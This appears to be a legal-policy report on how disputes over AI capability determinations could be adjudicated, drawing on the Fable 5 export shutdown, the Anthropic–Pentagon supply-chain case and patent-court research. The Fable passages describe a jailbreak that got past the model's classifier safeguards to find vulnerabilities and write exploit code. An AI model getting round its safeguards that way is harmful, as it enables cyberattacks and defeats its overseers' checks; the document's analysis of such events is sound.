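# Specialized Expert Tribunals or Ordinary Courts for Disputes over AI Capabilities

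## What an AI capability dispute is and where it can be taken today

An AI capability dispute is a disagreement about whether an AI model can do something dangerous enough to change what the law requires of its maker. In June 2026 the US government forced two commercial models off the market on a finding of roughly this kind. A developer may think such a finding is wrong, and so may a customer who loses access. Others may object when officials examine a model and decline to act. The obvious place to take these disputes is an ordinary court, where judges hear every kind of case and most have no technical training. The main alternative is a specialized body, perhaps with scientists or engineers among its members.

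A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability at which legal duties or restrictions begin. A *capability determination* is an official finding that a particular model has or has not crossed that threshold at a given moment. Legislators and regulators can debate where to set the threshold through the usual political process, but the determination is the part that somebody will want to appeal.

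### Why capability findings are contestable

A model that could do AI research by itself might speed up every other danger from AI, so this capability often appears on lists of things to test for. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for mandatory third-party testing in four areas. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, they were cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the rest. Suppose Congress adopted his proposal and attached duties to any model able to do the work of a competent AI research engineer with little supervision.

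To test whether a model has crossed that line, an evaluator first has to pick tasks. Speeding up a training program and deciding which idea deserves a month of experiments are both AI research, and a model may be superb at one and useless at the other. The evaluator also decides how much computing power the model gets, how many tries it has, and what software tools to build around it. A limited setup will miss abilities that a fuller one finds. "Competent engineer" has to mean specific people working for a set number of hours, because a model that beats them over eight hours may lose to them over two weeks. Even if everyone agrees on these choices and the model completes 70% of the tasks, whether it has crossed the line depends on how much the rest of the work depends on the missing 30%, which a test score doesn't show.

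Lawmakers could avoid having to measure capability by measuring something easier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators can check a model's count with high certainty, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats training compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, highly capable models will fall below the threshold.

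A threshold based on capability is more closely tied to the danger but leaves more to argue about. Drafters can name specific tests, which will become outdated, or describe the ability in general terms and leave the evaluation to whoever applies the rule. The main definition in Biden's order used general terms, and it covered a dangerous model even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. The argument in June 2026 was mostly about whether safeguards count.

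### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

The closest thing so far to a real capability case concerned hacking rather than research automation, and nobody had published a threshold. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks.

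Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon took the report to administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter in the late afternoon, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

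The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

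Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), noted. Anthropic therefore had the legal ground for the restrictions but no factual findings to dispute.

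David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as a request that the model read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

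Anthropic later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

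This is decent evidence, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. The government never made its evidence public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessments were handled elsewhere in the department, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office. Researchers there tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, though this account also comes from Anthropic.

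It's possible that neither side was wrong. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak provided with what any attacker could already get, and its tests found that the jailbreak added nothing. An official could accept that and still worry, because the model behind Fable's safeguards was, by Anthropic's own description, the best in the world at finding and exploiting software flaws, and somebody had got past those safeguards within days. One administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That resembles a capability threshold, but it reached the public through an anonymous remark after the fact. The main technical question was which of these two baselines to use, and no neutral body ever decided it.

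The parties settled instead. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more innocent coding requests. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's public explanation that two weeks of work with the company had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not learn from this explanation what to fix or how extensive the fix must be.

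Four members of the House, two from each party, had tried to get more information in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Among their twelve questions were which technical evaluations lay behind the finding and who took part in them, whether the capability was unique to this model, and whether the department had held every model to the same standard. They also asked what it would take to get the restriction lifted and who would decide. A reviewing court would want to know much the same things.

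### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

One case did reach a court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington. It asked a judge to vacate the directive and said it would also seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic, which was negotiating, did not join the suit.

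Legion's main argument was that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, because giving someone access to a model is not an "export". A user of Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions from between 2009 and 2014 in which Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the government's probable reading "a considerable stretch", but Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least facially plausible.

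Legion could have won on this point without the judge learning anything about hacking, but the company dropped the suit once its access was restored, as its own lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A government that can lift a restriction after 18 days can usually do so before a court rules.

### Executive Order 14409 and its missing appeal

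Ten days before the Lutnick letter, President Trump signed an order that was supposed to handle such cases more calmly. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The test covers only cyber abilities, so being able to automate AI research would not by itself qualify a model.

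Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out. The agencies finished the detailed framework by the August deadline, but the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

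The order provides no appeal, and under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Most executive orders include this disclaimer, which does not remove rights that come from other sources. The scheme is voluntary, so on paper the remedy for a developer who disputes a designation is to withdraw. To challenge the designation in court, the developer would have to identify another law that the government had broken and explain to a judge what harm a voluntary scheme had done.

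It is unclear how voluntary the order's process is. Companies that skip it now know that the Commerce bureau has other ways to restrict their models, Kessler told the House committee, according to S&P Global. On June 26, with Anthropic's models still restricted, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's approach amounts to licensing and calls on Congress to guarantee judicial review of any restriction on a model. The free-market R Street Institute likewise called the Fable directive the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. They have a point. If refusing the voluntary process exposes a company to an export control letter, the appeal that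 matters is the one under export control law.

### Appeals under export control law

That appeal starts inside the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules, anyone directly and adversely affected by a bureau action has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security. The exceptions do not include "is informed" letters, so Anthropic could apparently have used this route, and perhaps Legion too. The Under Secretary may grant or refuse an informal hearing. Courtroom rules of evidence do not apply. The Under Secretary must give a written decision with reasons within "a reasonable time", and that decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

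Anthropic would have been asking the Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to overrule a letter signed by his boss, on a technical question that he placed with another office. The time allowed for filing alone is more than twice as long as the shutdown.

Courts offer little review of export control decisions. People who object to a federal agency's decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the evidence. *Administrative procedure* (2024), the U.S. Code section that covers export control, exempts it from the Act's judicial review provisions, with two exceptions. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states concluded in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* that this exemption made the Commerce Department's export control functions, in effect, unreviewable.

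The appeals court in Washington, where Legion sued, still lets a challenger claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, beyond their legal powers. In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a spinning mill in Xinjiang made this claim after Commerce barred it from receiving US exports over alleged forced labor. The court denied the mill an injunction. A challenger must show that the agency plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, and judges defer further to the agency (accepting its view if it is reasonable) where national security is involved. The court likened such claims to a "Hail Mary pass" and held that neither a routine misreading of the statute nor a disputed finding of fact is enough.

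Under the *ultra vires* standard, a court could at least hear the argument that access is not an export. But no court would have reached the claim Anthropic cared about most, that the model is not as dangerous as the government says, because that claim disputes a finding of fact. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, as Anthropic did over its separate exclusion by the Pentagon, but such claims are usually about motive or fair procedure. If the government relies on classified information, its rules let it show that material to the judge *ex parte*, without the other side present.

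### What "specialized" can mean

A gap like this leads to proposals for a "specialized court," a term that combines three choices Congress can make separately: whether every dispute of a given kind must go to a single forum (*channeling*), whether that forum hears only one subject, and whether its members have technical training.

Existing institutions combine exclusive jurisdiction, subject specialization and technical expertise in different ways. Congress sends challenges to nationwide air-pollution rules to the D.C. Circuit, which is a generalist court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court handles a single subject, but its members are ordinary federal judges. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board has judges with scientific training. A generalist judge can also appoint a scientist as adviser for one case, which adds expertise without moving the case to a different court.

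Export appeals already go to one official, under a procedure that covers only export control actions. "A specialized forum for AI export disputes" would therefore differ little from the current one unless it also required expertise or independence.

Any better forum has to do well on four tests. The first is *competence*, the ability of its members to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. In June, they would have had to judge whether rerunning Amazon's prompts on weaker models was the right comparison, or whether Mythos's underlying strength mattered more.

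*Capture* occurs when a public body steadily comes to favor the interests of those it judges or those who control it. Few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for AI companies or would like to. The government can also apply pressure, as the Under Secretary's position shows.

Secrecy is a difficult issue in these disputes because the government has classified benchmarks to protect, the developer has trade secrets, and printing a working jailbreak in a public judgment would be dangerous. But a company can hardly rebut evidence it isn't allowed to see.

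*Legitimacy* is whether the losing side and the public have good reason to accept the result. It depends on factors such as authority from Congress, written reasons, and the same rule for every developer. The June letter was weak on legitimacy even if the officials were right about the danger. They restricted one company, which was already in court with the administration, under a standard that its competitors could not read.

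## How ordinary courts review technical findings

If Congress repealed the export control exemption, a developer could challenge a capability determination the way companies challenge other agency decisions. The judges would read the evidence the agency had and ask whether a reasonable official could have reached its conclusion. They would not test the model themselves, and most likely would have no experience testing AI models. Courts have reviewed findings about leaded gasoline, nuclear waste and industrial chemicals in this way since the 1970s, and judges have long disagreed about how closely to examine the science.

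### The closed record and the standard of review

The agency first hands over the *administrative record*, which consists of the documents, test results and comments it had when it decided. Judges normally consider nothing else, so a developer that runs a better experiment after the decision usually can't use it in court. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models came after the Lutnick letter, so a court would normally not have considered it. Government lawyers can't defend the decision with new reasons either, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that courts must judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave for it.

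Lawyers explain the record to the judges in written briefs. In a federal appeal, each side's main brief is usually limited to 13,000 words. Outsiders, including independent scientists, may file briefs as *amici*. Oral argument may last only 15 minutes a side. No witnesses testify, so nobody cross-examines the person who ran the evaluation.

The *standard of review* determines how far judges may substitute their own view for the agency's. Under *de novo* review, they decide the question afresh. Under the usual standard of the Administrative Procedure Act, they set aside a finding only if it is arbitrary or capricious. According to the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible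 to attribute to expertise.

Courts instead review findings from formal hearings, and findings under some statutes, for *substantial evidence*, meaning enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit held, in an opinion by Antonin Scalia, that this standard requires the same amount of factual support as the other one, though it sounds stricter. If Congress wanted courts to look harder at capability findings, switching from one standard to the other would do little.

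One determination can contain questions that judges treat differently. Suppose an agency finds that a model can automate AI research because it completed 70% of a set of tasks. The meaning of "automate" in the statute is a legal question, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges decide such questions for themselves. Whether the model completed 70% of the tasks is a question of fact, and judges accept the agency's answer if adequate evidence supports it. Whether the model could handle the rest of a researcher's job is partly a prediction, and judges are most reluctant to overturn an agency's predictions.

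A developer that wins in court usually gets a second decision from the same agency. The court *vacates* (cancels) the finding and *remands* the matter (sends it back to the agency), without declaring the model safe. The agency can then run another test, write better reasons and reach the same result. Sometimes judges remand without vacating, and the restriction stays in force while the agency reconsiders. The D.C. Circuit decides whether to vacate by weighing the seriousness of the agency's errors against the disruption that vacating would cause, a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). Government lawyers would argue that putting a dangerous model back on the market is very disruptive. A developer that waits a year for a new decision may have stopped selling the model by then.

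### Bazelon and Leventhal on learning the science

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed this if emissions from a fuel additive "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued. People also took in lead from food, water and paint, and no study could fully isolate the harm caused by car exhaust.

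A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's rule limiting lead in gasoline, but the full court reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that the EPA could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm, and he reviewed the studies at length to show that the agency had been reasonable. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, also reviewed the studies and concluded that they did not support the rule.

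Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with Wright but objected to judges reviewing the scientific evidence themselves. Such review by "technically illiterate judges", he wrote, is "dangerously unreliable". He thought courts should instead oversee the agency's procedure and make sure the agency exposed its reasoning to criticism from scientists and the public. He expected that criticism to reveal bad science without a judge having to find it.

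Judge Harold Leventhal, also in the majority, replied that Congress had told judges to review the substance of agency decisions and that they couldn't do so without understanding those decisions. He expected judges to acquire whatever technical background a case required and use it with restraint. He thought no review at all would be better than a "charade" in which the court approved something it had not understood.

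Bazelon had good reason to worry. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), a different appeals court struck down a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation, partly because the agency had estimated cancer risk from a single experiment with only 240 rats. The judges had examined the science closely, as Leventhal wanted, but the sample size they criticized was one of its stronger points, since 240 rats is a large group for such an experiment.

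But the Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's remedy in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), holding that judges generally can't make agencies follow procedures that Congress hasn't required. Congress can still require them itself. For example, a law on capability thresholds could make the agency publish its test methods, give the developer the results, and answer outside criticism before it decides. Secrecy would make outside criticism difficult, since most scientists can't criticize a classified benchmark.

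Leventhal's approach seems workable for some AI disputes. A judge with no technical training can understand why it matters that a much weaker model wrote the same exploit. The judge would find it far harder to tell whether the evaluators gave the model good enough tools or enough tries.

### Baltimore Gas and what deference leaves

The Supreme Court strongly endorsed judicial restraint in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once in permanent storage, would release nothing harmful into the environment, although no permanent storage site existed. The D.C. Circuit rejected the assumption, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions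 within its special expertise at the frontiers of science. The United States still has no permanent site for spent fuel from its power plants, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

A finding that a model could soon speed up AI research is clearly a prediction at the frontier of science, so it is unclear whether a court would have anything left to review.

Courts still have a fair amount of room to review technical findings. O'Connor distinguished scientific predictions from simple findings of fact, and a test score is closer to a simple fact. She also relied on the Commission's openness about its uncertainty and its caution in related estimates. An agency that hid its doubts would have a weaker claim to the same deference.

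The Court ruled against an agency in *State Farm* only 18 days later. The agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that the belts would do much good. It had never considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the Court could spot without engineering expertise.

Judges sometimes examine an agency's method more closely. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's classification of an industrial chemical as high-risk. The agency had used a generic computer model of how pollutants spread through air, and the court found no rational relationship between the model and the way this chemical behaves. A developer could similarly argue that a benchmark doesn't measure the ability named in the threshold.

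Courts can also reject an invented reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official explanation did not match what officials had done. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* applies that case to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The principle in its title suits capability disputes. Judges defer because the agency knows more than they do, and they have less reason to defer if officials decided first and asked the technical staff afterward.

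In the Fable 5 dispute, a court applying these rules could have demanded the evaluation behind the letter and asked why the government restricted Anthropic but not its competitors. It could also have required officials to choose a baseline, either what the jailbreak added or how strong the underlying model was, and to explain their choice. But it would not have told them which baseline was right. Ordinary review is fairly good at catching an agency that didn't do the analysis, but it offers much less protection when an agency analyzes the evidence carefully and still reaches the wrong conclusion.

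### Experts, advisers and special masters

A generalist judge who needs help with technical evidence can appoint an expert witness under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, with or without the parties' agreement. The expert reports any findings to both sides, who can question the expert under oath before trial and again in court. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares that the judge sets. Judges seldom use this power. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed trial judges for a 1993 report. About one in five had appointed such an expert, and roughly half of those had done so only once.

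A *technical adviser* works more like a law clerk with scientific training. The adviser teaches the judge in private, gives no evidence, and usually faces no cross-examination. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court approved the practice after a trial judge had consulted an economist about an injured child's lost earnings. But the court said such appointments should be "hen's-teeth rare". That caution makes sense because an adviser with a slanted view of the field could mislead the judge, with neither side there to object.

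A *special master* can do more of the judge's work, including holding hearings and proposing findings. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the judge decides any objections to those findings afresh. A judge cannot hand over a case's central questions just because the case is difficult. For that reason, the D.C. Circuit in 1998 cancelled the appointment of law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in a government case against Microsoft.

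All of this fits a trial better than review of an agency's record. If a court-appointed expert reran the agency's evaluation, the result would be new evidence, and a court that relied on it would be making the finding itself. Judges can still take lessons in the technology, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2000, when it had Michael Hites, a university technology officer, give its judges a tutorial on computing before they heard Microsoft's antitrust appeal. A similar session on how evaluators test models, with both sides present, would cost little and add nothing to the evidence.

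### The breast implant science panel

Courts made their most ambitious use of Rule 706 in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women sued the manufacturers, claiming that implants had caused lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and other diseases of the connective tissue and immune system. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama handled the federal cases together before trial. In 1996 he appointed a panel of four scientists: an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. He asked them how far the existing research supported a link between implants and these diseases, and whether opposing views were legitimate disagreement within their professions.

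The panel took about two years and cost about $800,000. In late 1998, it reported finding no consistent association between implants and any of the established connective tissue diseases, and no convincing laboratory evidence that silicone disturbed the immune system in a way that would cause them.

No judge or jury had to accept the panel's findings, unlike those of some scientific panels outside the courts. But Pointer arranged for the members to testify on video, so that courts around the country could use their evidence without calling them repeatedly. The report badly weakened the remaining claims of systemic disease, and many cases settled. The panel was not solely responsible, since an Institute of Medicine committee reached much the same conclusion in 1999. The report also came too late for Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

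Even a panel chosen for its neutrality had trouble with conflicts of interest. Its rheumatologist, Peter Tugwell, had dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the defendants, while he was serving. Lawyers for the women asked Pointer to throw out the report, but he refused. Frontier AI has so few experts that conflicts like this would be harder to avoid.

In 1996 Robert Jones, a judge in Oregon, appointed four technical advisers and held a hearing on the science. By December, almost two years before Pointer's panel reported, he had excluded the plaintiffs' evidence that implants cause systemic disease. Even that timetable would be slow for a dispute over a new AI model. A panel on a new model would also have to run most of the tests itself, whereas the implant scientists could read decades of research on a product that had changed little.

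### Anthropic v. Department of War

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) is the best recent test of how a generalist court handles technical claims about AI. It was a supply-chain case rather than a capability threshold case. The Department of War (the Pentagon) said that it could not rely on the supplier, not that Claude had become too capable.

Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. He used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. A challenge under the older statute, section 3252 of the military procurement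 code, could go to an ordinary trial court, and Anthropic filed one in California. The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice.

The department's first technical claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In the California case, Anthropic submitted evidence that this was impossible, and the government did not rebut it. A model does not change once the department has installed it, and Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)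 that Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of shutdowns in a declaration on March 17 but not in his next one, a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version and that the department can't keep using old ones "trapped in amber", so he did not need the shutdown theory. This is a sensible reading of the technology, and the judges reached it without an appointed expert. They had a four-volume appendix, supplemental briefs they ordered after argument, and 16 sets of *amici*, including employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the opinion and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

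Most of the case depended on how the 2018 act defines the risk it covers: that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny its use. Katsas held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. The majority found "ample support" for the designation in these facts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) notes that the majority called for "more deference"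 because the question involved national security. CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

The statute also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that the department could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of the model. Even if the department was wrong to skip advance notice, the error was harmless because Anthropic later got to respond and Hegseth turned it down.

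Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage" as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose.

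Lin had ruled the other way in California on August 27, a month before the D.C. Circuit. Parloff reported for Lawfare that both sides had agreed she could decide on the written record. She found that record "slim", and the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo from Michael. Government lawyers used the language of *Baltimore Gas* in asking her to be "most deferential" to predictions within the department's special expertise. She found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage, even with maximum deference. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the company's public criticism set it apart. She held that the designation was arbitrary and that the government had retaliated against protected speech.

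Lin's ruling also shows how far a trial judge can go beyond a closed record. The government's file contained nothing on how Anthropic's technology works, so she admitted a company declaration as background, though she said she would have reached the same result without it. As evidence of pretext, she considered an email from outside the record in which Michael told Anthropic, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also refused to send the matter back with the designation still in force. The D.C. Circuit had done that in cases brought by other organizations after purely procedural errors, but here the errors were substantive, and the government had shown no harm from her earlier injunction, which had suspended its actions for five months.

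Judges with technical training would not have settled most of the conflict. Section 3252 covers only an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that narrower definition. The courts also disagreed about motive and about whether the procedural errors mattered, and technical training does not help a judge decide either question.

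But expertise might have helped on one point. Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. Lin found that the two disputed prohibitions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. She also found that one well-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security users. These findings don't strictly contradict the majority, since general training can make a model refuse things that no contract mentions. Still, a technically qualified member might have asked how often the national security version refuses legitimate military work, which somebody could have tested.

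Even on an expedited schedule, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days from petition to decision. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation, describing the risk to Anthropic as "relatively contained" financial harm and saying it would not lightly manage military procurement during an active conflict. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude by September. Channeling review to the D.C. Circuit gave the government and its contractors one court to watch, but the answer was slow, and Hegseth's use of a second statute meant there was more than one answer.

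On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former national security officials and Catholic theologians have backed the request. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling may not last either, since the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). If the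 full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading of "manipulate", Anthropic could win there without any judge reexamining how Claude works.

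## Whether specialist judges decide technical cases more accurately

The main argument for a specialized court is that its judges will get more technical questions right. This is hard to test because courts seldom find out afterward whether they were right. Most of the evidence comes from American patent law, where hundreds of generalist trial judges decide disputes about technology and a single appeals court, the Federal Circuit, reviews their decisions.

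A specialist judge could have three advantages over a generalist: scientific training, experience deciding many similar cases, and advice from people who work for neither side.

### Moore's count of misread patents

A patent ends with *claims*, sentences that define what the inventor owns. When the parties dispute a word in a claim, the trial judge decides what it would mean to someone skilled in the field. This step, called *claim construction*, often settles the whole case. For most of the period these studies cover, the Federal Circuit reviewed such rulings de novo, without deferring to the trial judge, so its decisions show how often it disagreed with the judge's reading.

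Moore (2001), in *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?*, collected all 323 claim construction appeals that the Federal Circuit decided from April 1996 through 2000. The court rejected the trial judge's reading of 28% of the disputed terms and found at least one mistake in 33% of the cases. Trial judges erred on the technical phrase "memory selection second switch means" and on the ordinary words "between", "a" and "when". Their record did not improve much over the five years.

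The one-in-three error rate doesn't show whether specialists would do better, because Moore, who later became the Federal Circuit's chief judge, had no specialist trial judges to compare with these generalists. Her study also covers only appealed rulings, and losing parties may be more likely to appeal when they think the judge made a mistake.

Moore compared the appeals judges with one another and found that the four with technical backgrounds, out of twelve active judges, were about as likely as their colleagues to disagree with a trial judge. This is weak evidence against technical training, because the judges sat mostly in panels of three and dissented only 15 times over 496 disputed terms. If a technically trained judge persuaded two colleagues without that training, all three votes would look the same in Moore's data. Most of the court's law clerks also had science or engineering backgrounds,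 so even the judges without technical training had technical help.

### Whether trial judges improve with practice

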